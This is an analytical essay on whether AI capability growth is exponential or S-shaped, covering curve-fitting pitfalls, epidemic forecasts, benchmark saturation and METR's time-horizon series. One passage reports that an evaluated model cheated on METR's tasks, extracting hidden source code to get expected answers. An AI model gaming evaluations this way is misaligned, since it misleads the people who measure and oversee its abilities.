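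A new method could also take over when spending levels off, as each type of aircraft engine took over from the last. In his follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander responds to people who think AGI is far off because it will require a "new paradigm". He argues that how far off it is depends on how big the required change is. He lists landmarks on the way to today's language models, including the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024.

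The last three gaps in this list are seven, five and two years, but they may make another advance within a few years seem more likely than it is. Recent steps tend to look more important than old ones, and the list leaves out backpropagation, the training method that researchers took up widely in the 1980s. The list also contains a gap of 43 years. The next method may not be ready when the current one levels off, and a delay of even a decade would give people much more time to prepare.

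### Whether a forecast should include the bend

*All Exponentials are Eventually S-Curves* calls exponentials "always the wrong model" for growth and objects to forecasts that leave out its eventual end. It says forecasters should state which inputs the growth depends on and how fast they are running out. However, it does not claim that the end is near, and it describes all growth so far as a flat line compared with what is physically possible.

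Many replies on LessWrong defended the exponential as a local approximation. Someone calculating where a baseball will land treats gravity as constant because it weakens only negligibly over the ball's height. A forecaster could likewise use an exponential for the next few years and end the chart there. The post's author answered that what a forecaster leaves out still harms people. An investor who never considers a market crash loses money when one comes, whether or not he made a prediction.

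The commenter who made the baseball comparison later noticed a flaw in it. A ball falls back towards the ground, where assuming constant gravity is accurate, but exponential growth quickly carries a quantity away from the range where the exponential is accurate. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold allows only about ten more doublings.

Adding a bend to a forecast is useful only if the forecaster has some idea where to put it. Suppose capability stands at 1 today and would double every year if nothing held it back. After five years, an exponential forecast gives 32. A logistic forecast gives 31.9 with a ceiling of 10,000, 24 with a ceiling of 100, and just under 8 with a ceiling of 10. The closer the ceiling is, the more the bend lowers the forecast. A forecaster who assumes capability is at half its ceiling when it is at 1% will make a much larger error than one who uses a plain exponential.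 Past data are little help in placing the ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that small errors in the data can lead to very different curves.

One commenter who had used S-curves to forecast the adoption of new technologies could often estimate how long adoption would take from start to finish, but found the midpoint and the final level much harder to predict. He suggested giving a range for each, or saying openly that the ceiling is too far away to affect the forecast. This answers most of the post's complaint without requiring forecasters to know where growth will end. Saying openly that the ceiling is irrelevant also makes the disagreement easier to see, because others can challenge that claim.

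Another commenter expected AI to slow down soon. He had bet Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, $250 that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow more slowly than an exponential. The commenter said he had a long list of concrete reasons specific to AI, and that fitting an S-curve to the data was not one of them.

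## Whether early data can show where a curve will bend

The commenter who bet against Kokotajlo was wise not to rely on a fitted S-curve. While a logistic curve is still far below its ceiling, the ceiling has almost no effect on the curve's shape, and errors in the data easily hide that small effect.

Let y be the logistic curve and E the exponential that it follows at the start. The solution of the logistic equation links the two:

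1/y = 1/E + 1/L

Multiplying by y and rearranging gives

(E − y)/E = y/L

The left-hand side is the fraction by which the curve falls short of its exponential, and the right-hand side is the share of the ceiling it has reached. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling is therefore 1% below the exponential, and one at 10% is 10% below. The same rule explains the 3% gap in week five of the town's epidemic.

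### How measurement error hides the shortfall

A 10% shortfall would be fairly easy to see if forecasters knew the original exponential. But they usually have to estimate its growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower estimate hides most of the shortfall. Between 1% and 10% of the ceiling, an exponential that grows 4% more slowly than the original stays within 1.3% of the logistic curve. Even between 1% and 50%, one that grows 15% more slowly stays within about 15%. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, Stuart Armstrong describes the task as distinguishing two exponentials with nearly equal growth rates at the very beginning of their range.

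Perfect data would solve the problem for a logistic curve. The curve has three unknowns (its growth rate, its ceiling and its position in time), so three exact measurements are enough to find them. If a, b and c are counts at equal intervals, the ceiling is

L = b(ab + bc − 2ac) / (b² − ac)

In exponential growth b² equals ac, so the denominator is zero and there is no ceiling. Early on a logistic curve the two terms are still nearly equal, so a small error in any count changes the result greatly. The town had 794 cases in week three, 3,104 in week five and 11,358 in week seven. The formula gives a ceiling of about 99,000 from these counts, which is 1% off only because the counts are rounded to whole numbers. If the middle count is 3% too high, the formula gives about 55,000. If it is 3% too low, the formula gives about 1.2 million, twelve times the town's population. If it is 4% too low,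 the formula gives no ceiling, because the growth rate appears to be rising.

Statisticians call a model structurally identifiable if unlimited, error-free data would determine its parameters, and practically identifiable if real data can determine them. The logistic curve, whose parameters include its ceiling, is structurally identifiable but often not practically identifiable. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), simulated data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve were consistent with an extremely wide range of ceilings, even though the ceiling was structurally identifiable.

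Errors of a few per cent are small for most real data. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) uses errors of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% in its simulations. Official figures can also change after publication. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), the forecaster Modis recalls updating his curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years and finding that the official figures for the original period now differed from his by as much as 80%.

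Measures of AI capability also have weaknesses. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR normally had about four human attempts at each task, and for 29% of the tasks it had no valid timings and used a value supplied by an expert. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A series of AI systems whose ability rose steadily would move quickly through the easy range and then seem to slow down, even if they were nowhere near a ceiling. An uneven scale like this could imitate a bend or hide one, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential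 trend in METR's chart.

More measurements reduce only some of these errors. If the errors are independent, they average out, and enough data will eventually distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential. But an uneven scale affects every system in the same range in the same way, so testing more systems would not remove the distortion.

### Damping that leaves no early trace

All of this assumes that growth is logistic, and hence that damping starts at once and increases in a straight line. Sandberg and colleagues use their general damping factor H(y) to show what can happen otherwise. Their simplest example is

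H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

This means that H(y) is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. Below half the ceiling, H(y) is 1, so growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H(y) falls steadily and reaches zero at the ceiling. The inflection point is exactly at the halfway mark, and the curve keeps its full growth rate until it gets there. It then goes from 50% to 90% of the ceiling in about 1.6 times its original doubling time.

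Sandberg and colleagues plot this curve for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four curves are identical up to 0.25, and the two with the highest ceilings stay identical up to 1. Even with infinitely many perfect measurements below 0.25, no one could tell which of the four curves was being measured. Fitting a logistic curve to those measurements would still produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate would come from the assumption that growth is logistic, and its apparent precision would be false.

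Even data that reach the inflection point may not be enough to determine how high the curve will go. Another of their plots shows four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at 0.5, then damp at different speeds and level off at heights between about 0.67 and 1. Armstrong made a similar comparison in his post, using several damping factors that behave almost identically at the start, including one that does not switch on until later. The resulting curves ended up at very different heights.

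Late damping is realistic because the causes of early growth can differ from the causes of the eventual limit. Marketing theory divides the buyers of a new technology into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales come only from the first two groups. If the later groups behave differently, early sales contain no information about how many of them will buy. A possible equivalent in AI is a limit on developers' budgets. It would not slow capability growth until developers reached it, so earlier capability scores would contain no trace of it.

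Sandberg and colleagues also give an example in which nobody chose the damping factor by hand. They simulated an infection spreading through a population split into two groups, one with 10% of the people and the other with 90%. In one version, people in the small group have a 30% chance of being immune, people in the large group have an 80% chance, and infected people can pass the infection on after a day. The other version has different levels of immunity and a ten-day incubation period. Total case numbers in the two versions match for 18 days and then diverge sharply. Anyone working from the case numbers on day 18 should have made the same forecast for both outbreaks, and it would have been badly wrong for at least one.

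### Why fitted curves bend too soon

S-curves fitted to poor data tend to bend too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated another outbreak and fitted a new logistic curve each time more cases came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast, until the real inflection point arrived. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so placing that point in the present implies a ceiling of twice the present level, and early estimates of the ceiling tend towards that value.

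An S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so it is least likely to be observed halfway up. This weakens the case for guessing that the ceiling is twice the present level, which is a natural guess for someone who knows only that the ceiling is higher. The guess resembles the reasoning behind Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has, and that reasoning requires every stage of the process to be equally likely.

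Modis noticed the same bias after fitting, by his own count, 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves. He says the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, whatever program is used, and that noisy data make this worse. To compensate, he fits several curves with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He attributes this to bad luck and points out that the miss was within his expected margin of error.

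One remedy would be to find out the growth rate from some other source, so that the data only have to reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues tested this on a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1, a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0:

1. They took five points, at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1. The true values at these times run from 0.7% of the ceiling to 27%.
2. They added a random error to each point, with a standard deviation of 0.05.
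3. They estimated the curve by Bayesian updating, which starts from a range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. At the start, they treated every growth rate from 0 to 4 as equally likely, along with every ceiling from 0 to 2 and every inflection time from −4 to 4.
4. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times with new random errors, then did it all again with the growth rate fixed at its true value.

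When the growth rate was unknown, estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When it was known, they averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Knowing the growth rate brought the average estimate three times as close to the true ceiling.

These averages make the task look easier than it is. A forecaster has only one set of data, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger. The estimates were also more spread out when the growth rate was known. If the standard deviations describe how much the estimates differed between trials, a typical miss was a little under 0.2 in both cases. The choice of starting range also matters. The range ran from 0 to 2 and the true ceiling was 1, so a forecaster who ignored the data and always guessed the middle would have been right every time. The data were weak, since the standard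 deviation of the errors was larger than the true value at the first three points.

### Failed forecasts of oil and epidemics

Predictions of "peak oil" show how long this mistake can last. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. He modeled the total oil extracted so far as an S-curve, which means yearly production rises and falls in a bell shape. World production was still increasing decades later, while other forecasters kept predicting that the peak was close. They had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a peak, because oil is finite and the remainder becomes too expensive to extract. Sandberg and colleagues, who collected these predictions, note that not all of them came directly from a fitted S-curve.

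Forecasts of COVID-19 failed in a similar way, but much faster. Logistic curves fitted the first Chinese outbreaks well in retrospect, which encouraged people to use them for forecasting. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 forecast that the pandemic would peak in late October of that year, with a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many infections. The method was not the only cause of the error, because the forecasters could not have known about later waves or government mistakes. But predictions from S-curves were consistently too low, which is consistent with the bias towards an early bend.

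The logistic curve was once a popular way for demographers to forecast populations, but according to *The Use of Sigmoids in Modelling and Forecasting Human Populations*, it had fallen out of favour by 1940 because of its poor results. The methods that replaced it did not forecast well either.

The most careful study of the problem concerns Spain's first wave of COVID-19. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, used a standard model of infection and added a lockdown. People who can still catch the virus enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, for instance because they have essential jobs or break the rules. If each case would infect R₀ other people without a lockdown, the lockdown eventually lowers that number to

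R₀ × p/(p + q)

If the result is below 1, the epidemic dies out. If it is above 1, case numbers keep growing exponentially, but at a lower rate, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so a bend doesn't prove that the lockdown is working well enough to end the epidemic.

The two growth rates can be very different. In the middle estimates for Spain, cases double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and every 31 days in the long run. On a chart, that change would look like growth approaching a ceiling. The preprint of *Predictability* (2020) points out that the usual S-curves cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. Someone who fits an S-curve assumes there is a ceiling and uses the data only to estimate where it is. A slowdown in AI progress could likewise be a change to a slower exponential, such as a return to the pace before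 April 2024.

Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spanish data from 1 to 29 March 2020, when new cases were clearly slowing. The model matched the past closely, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The lockdown brought the epidemic to a peak in only 26% of the cases consistent with the data. The real peak came around 18 April, but this does not prove the forecast wrong, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. No curve fitted to the earlier data could have accounted for that closure.

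To find out how much of the uncertainty came from bad data, the researchers also generated complete, error-free data from the model itself, using settings under which the lockdown fails. A fit to the growth phase gave the lockdown a 3% chance of succeeding, so it got the basic outcome right. But the possible paths of the epidemic still spread out widely after a short time, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

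### How soon forecasts improve after the turning point

Forecasts often improve quickly once growth has visibly turned. Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak had a turning point on 24 May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a curve to data up to 25 May and estimated a maximum of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. With data up to 29 May the estimate rose to 271, and by 6 June it had settled at about 249, give or take two, just outside the first range. The outbreak's three turning points became detectable five to ten days after they happened.

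The Toronto outbreak also shows why a correctly identified turning point can mislead. The first wave levelled off in March, but the epidemic started growing again in late April, so anyone who had taken the levelling-off as the end of the outbreak in early April would have been wrong.

*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) compares how much case data reveal about different features of an epidemic. By the time an outbreak peaks, the data on average make the correct timing and height of the peak more than 20 times as probable as they seemed beforehand, but the outbreak's final size often remains poorly determined. A forecaster might therefore recognise that growth has started to slow well before they can say where it will stop.

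Some forecasts do succeed. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports that a forecast finished on 10 April correctly predicted the turning point on 13 April. But that was only three days ahead, in a city under an extremely strict lockdown. Researchers are also more likely to publish a forecast that came true, so we can't infer much from one success about how often such forecasts work.

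### Knowledge that improves a forecast

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, by Debecker and Modis, draws on about 35,000 fits to simulated data. It reports with 90% confidence that the error in the estimated ceiling is below 20% if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. Modis later gave the confidence level as 95%. A rule of thumb from early in the COVID-19 pandemic is that predictions become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its ceiling. Both rules are hard to apply to an unfinished curve, because nobody can tell whether it has passed a third or a half without already knowing the ceiling.

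Information from outside the data can break this circle, and the best kind is an understanding of what drives the growth and what will stop it. During the Zika epidemic of 2015–16 in Brazil, case numbers did not give a stable estimate of the final total until slightly after the turning point. But mosquitoes spread the virus, and in Brazil they become scarce from May every year. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* uses this fact alone to suggest that the turning point would come before May 2016. The estimates also improved as the assumed turning point got closer to the true one.

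Knowing the ceiling from separate evidence also helps to predict where a curve will bend. An infection cannot reach more people than there are, and in a simple model it can no longer sustain its spread once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the average number of people each case infects at first. That share is 50% if R₀ is two and 75% if it is four. When a disease is new, however, estimates of R₀ are uncertain. For AI, the 100% limit on test scores cannot serve as the ceiling, because it limits the score rather than the AI's ability.

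Once the ceiling is known, the form of damping may matter much less. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point when the original exponential would have reached the ceiling. With the delayed damping of Sandberg and colleagues, the inflection point comes only one doubling time earlier. Armstrong therefore suggests drawing the exponential up to the known ceiling and then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it.

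Symmetry is less useful, because it helps only after the inflection point. If a curve slows down the same way it sped up, its inflection point is at half the ceiling, so doubling the level at that point gives the ceiling. But a forecaster needs separate evidence that the curve is symmetric. A Gompertz curve has its inflection point below half the ceiling, so a forecaster who assumed it was symmetric would put the ceiling about 26% too low.

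Without this knowledge, a fitted ceiling can still serve as a rough bound. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound if damping grows in proportion to the level or faster. If damping is already strong while the level is low, the estimate is better treated as an upper bound. Choosing between the two again requires some idea of the mechanism.

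### Why smooth growth does not rule out a near bend

Early data is weak evidence of when AI progress will slow. This point is often made against people who predict a slowdown soon, but it applies equally to people who infer from a smooth exponential that the slowdown is far away. With the delayed damping described above, a quantity at 49% of its ceiling has the same history as one at 1% of a much higher ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit a curve to METR's data that puts the inflection point in June 2025, but they accept that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

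If growth is logistic, the absence of a visible slowdown provides only a little information. Suppose measurements could reveal a 20% shortfall from the original exponential, and none has appeared. By the y/L rule, the quantity is then below 20% of its ceiling. A logistic curve takes two of its original doubling times to go from 20% of its ceiling to the inflection point at 50%, so the inflection point is at least that far away. For a quantity that initially doubles every six months, this guarantees only one more year before growth begins to slow in absolute terms. Being able to detect a 10% shortfall would add only about seven months to that guarantee.

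## What the record of AI progress shows so far

Results from the same AI models can form an S-curve on one chart, a straight line on another and an exponential on a third. Much of the difference comes from what the vertical axis measures, so a flattening or steepening curve does not always mean that AI progress is slowing down or speeding up.

### Test scores that bend at 100%

In July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the test saturated. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had since corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43. A score this close to 100% has to flatten, whether or not the models'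 mathematical ability keeps growing.

A standard equation from item-response theory, the statistics of exam scoring, shows why. If a model has ability θ and a problem has difficulty b, the chance that the model solves the problem is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a determines how sharply the chance rises with ability. Suppose that a is 1, that all the problems are equally hard and that ability rises one unit at a time. The score then goes from 5% to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The first two steps more than double the score, which looks like exponential growth, and the last adds only seven points. Ability rose at the same pace throughout.

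*Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, for drawing exponential curves through four tests with percentage scores. On GDPval, a test of professional work, his curve doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April 2026. The criticism is correct, since no score can pass 100%. But the essay is wrong to treat the S-shape of the scores as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly, because steadily rising ability produces the same shape.

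When a harder test replaces an older one, AI models' scores fall back to the bottom of a curve. GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval in March 2026. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a tougher test meant to replace it, with tasks in 11 fields and a limit of eight hours for each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra completed 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the scores, so those scores understate what the models could do without the filters.

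The same model can appear at two points on the curve on the same test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a software layer OpenAI designed, and 62.7% with a neutral one. The choice of layer therefore determines whether progress on the test seems to be over or has more than a third left to go.

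Spending also affects these scores. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, another of Mollick's four tests, the leading model cost $8.08 per attempt, while an older model at a medium setting cost $0.28. A chart of the best scores therefore reflects both better models and bigger budgets, and model improvement and spending growth may slow at different times.

### Points on one scale, multiples on another

Some scales have no upper limit but still change the shape of growth. Chess ratings, for example, turn exponential gains into a straight line. The Epoch Capabilities Index is similar, in that adding points multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem. Its scale is fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes and hours, so steady progress shows up as repeated doubling. Before comparing the two measures, Epoch AI took the logarithm of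 the time horizon, which turns the doublings into roughly equal steps.

A rise of 15 points a year on Epoch's index and a METR time horizon that doubles every four months can therefore describe the same progress, with about five points for each doubling. The first looks linear and the second exponential because they use different units. Acceleration would appear as more points per year on Epoch's index and as a shorter doubling time in METR's series.

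Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The best score rose by 16 points in the about 13 months between the releases of GPT-5 and Astra, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since April 2024. The order changes with the subject. Astra has 170 points in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167.

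### METR's time horizon and its doubling times

METR's series is the main evidence for exponential growth. METR measured models up to November 2025 on its original set of tasks, or suite, and replaced it in January 2026. The scores on the two suites are not interchangeable:

| Model | Date | Original suite | Suite of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | about 4 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | – |
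| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | – | at least 16 h |

The values for o3 and Grok 4 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the original value for Opus 4.5 comes from *The Autonomous Frontier* (Zero Shot Press).

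Everyone who fits a curve to this series finds rapid growth, but they disagree about how rapid. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was a doubling every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. METR's figures from January 2026 were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Converting them into yearly growth shows how much is at stake:

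| Models counted | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

*METR Time Horizons* describes recent growth as about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's summary, gives a doubling time of four months.

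Over short periods, a single model can change the estimated doubling time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out 217 days after o3, and the difference between their horizons implies a doubling every 266 days. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days later, and measuring from o3 to Opus 4.5 instead gives 134 days. Someone looking at the chart on 20 November 2025 could have seen a slowdown, then an acceleration a week later.

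In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The correction matters for a claim such as "AI can now do a five-hour task", but it barely affects the trend. A 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling. If it applied only to the newest models, a doubling time of 89 days, measured over two years, would lengthen to about 93 days.

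METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. A later re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

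Doubling times are more robust than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect them. But an error that grows with task length would distort them. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to unusually skilled people, they would have finished sooner than ordinary professionals, and the measured horizons of recent models would be too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

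### Where the task suite runs out

A time horizon has no upper limit, but it is estimated from a suite of tasks of limited length. When a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the estimate depends on the few longest tasks, so time horizons have a problem similar to that of bounded test scores.

In January, METR (2026) tried to extend the range of its task suite by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's February progress report (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which gives a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview's time horizon.

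The forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, show how fast models reached this limit. In January 2026, her middle estimate for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and the low end of her range was 15. The older trend would have given a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

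Models that cheat make measurement harder still. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so the result reflects METR's scoring rules as much as the model's abilities. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

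METR's update of 20 November 2026 includes longer tasks that extend into the range where the old suite could not distinguish a slowdown from continued growth. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

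### How much harder a longer task is

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. If p is a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the assumption is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α is the model's ability and β is how much each doubling of t lowers its chances. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve that could rise faster or more slowly over different ranges of t. The fitted curve was nearly flat across the easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

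Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve on tasks they had left out of the fitting. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, although much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The easy stretch mainly affects the record in 2023 and 2024. It accounts for part of the rise in the horizon from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The newest models since then have been above the easy stretch, so it cannot explain why the horizon grew faster in 2025 and early 2026.

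Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's logarithmic chart, so the steady trend is not just a product of the odd relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are. Their analysis does not show that the trend will continue, because tasks longer than the present ones could again be unusually easy or hard for AI.

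### A fitted ceiling and the models that passed it

The paper by Ge, Bastani and Bastani argues that METR's series is already bending. They took the 15 models that had set records on the original suite, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The two δs set the steepness of the curve and its position in time. The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. It typically misses by about 5 minutes (a mean squared error of 27), compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (a mean squared error of 340).

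The S-curve's apparently decisive win mostly reflects the choice of error measure. Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimises squared errors in minutes, so the newest models influence the fit most. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the total squared error, while giving GPT-4 eight minutes instead of four, which is wrong by a factor of two, adds only 16. An S-curve that fits the last few models closely can therefore be far off proportionally on the first few and still have a low total error.

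METR fits its exponential to logarithms, so an error of a given percentage counts equally for every model. On that measure, the error for GPT-4 counts about 50 times as much as the error for GPT-5. METR's exponential is the best fit to all six years on this measure, but it need not also have the smallest error in minutes. Measuring error in minutes is reasonable for someone who cares only about the latest models, but it favours a curve fitted in minutes.

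Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also note that they tested their curves on the same data used to fit them, and that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and present the S-curve as an alternative that deserves equal attention. Their version for the ICML machine-learning conference has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though in the abstract they still disclaim any rigorous forecast.

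Later models can be used to test the fit directly. The fitted inflection point is in June 2025, when the longest horizon was between o3's 92 minutes and Grok 4's 110. The fitted ceiling is twice that level, or roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, reached 289 minutes on the same suite. This one result could be chance, because its 95% range began at 109 minutes, below the ceiling.

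The next two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, are much further above the ceiling, but METR measured them on the new suite, which tends to give longer horizons. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 56% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Raising the ceiling by 56% to allow for this gives about five hours and 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the low end of its range is almost exactly at the raised ceiling. The low end for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours. The ceiling that fitted the data well in November 2025 proved too low within about four months. S-curves fitted to unfinished growth tend to bend too early in this way.

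### How successive techniques keep growth going

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Both b (basic models) and r (reasoning) are S-curves, and r applies only to models that reason. On this account, basic models levelled off as scaling them became too expensive, and reasoning then drove growth. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

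Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials in place of the S-curves, but the result is little evidence against exponential growth. The squared error was 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials, which they take as a sign that levelling off is more plausible. However, METR's simple exponential has an error of 340, and the version with two exponentials is almost identical to it when γ₂ is tiny, so its best fit should not be worse. The larger error must come from the fitting method, which was designed to predict success on individual tasks rather than to minimise errors in minutes.

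The forecast of this two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came too early to test it. The signs since then are against it. GPT-6 Astra kept Epoch's index on its trend in September, and METR found continued exponential growth on some tasks in its November update. However, Ge and colleagues' forecast applies only if there is no new breakthrough as large as reasoning. If growth continues, they can say that a breakthrough must have occurred, so the forecast is hard to refute unless people first agree on what counts as one.

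Their theorem shows more generally how S-curves can add up to something like an exponential. It multiplies k S-curves with inflection points at equal intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Each factor grows exponentially at the same rate well before its inflection point and hardly grows well after it, so the product's growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of techniques that have not yet levelled off. With four techniques, the growth rate falls to three quarters of its original value, then a half, then a quarter, then zero. The doubling time lengthens to one and a third times its original length, then twice, then four times. On a chart with errors as large as METR's, the early stages would be easy to mistake for a single exponential.

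In the theorem, all the techniques are already growing at the start, so the growth rate can only fall. For the growth rate to stay constant, new techniques have to start growing as old ones level off. Suppose each technique eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten. The horizon then doubles every 7.2 months on average if a new technique takes over every two years, and every 3.6 months if one takes over every year. These figures are close to METR's long-run and recent doubling times, respectively, but that does not show that progress worked this way.

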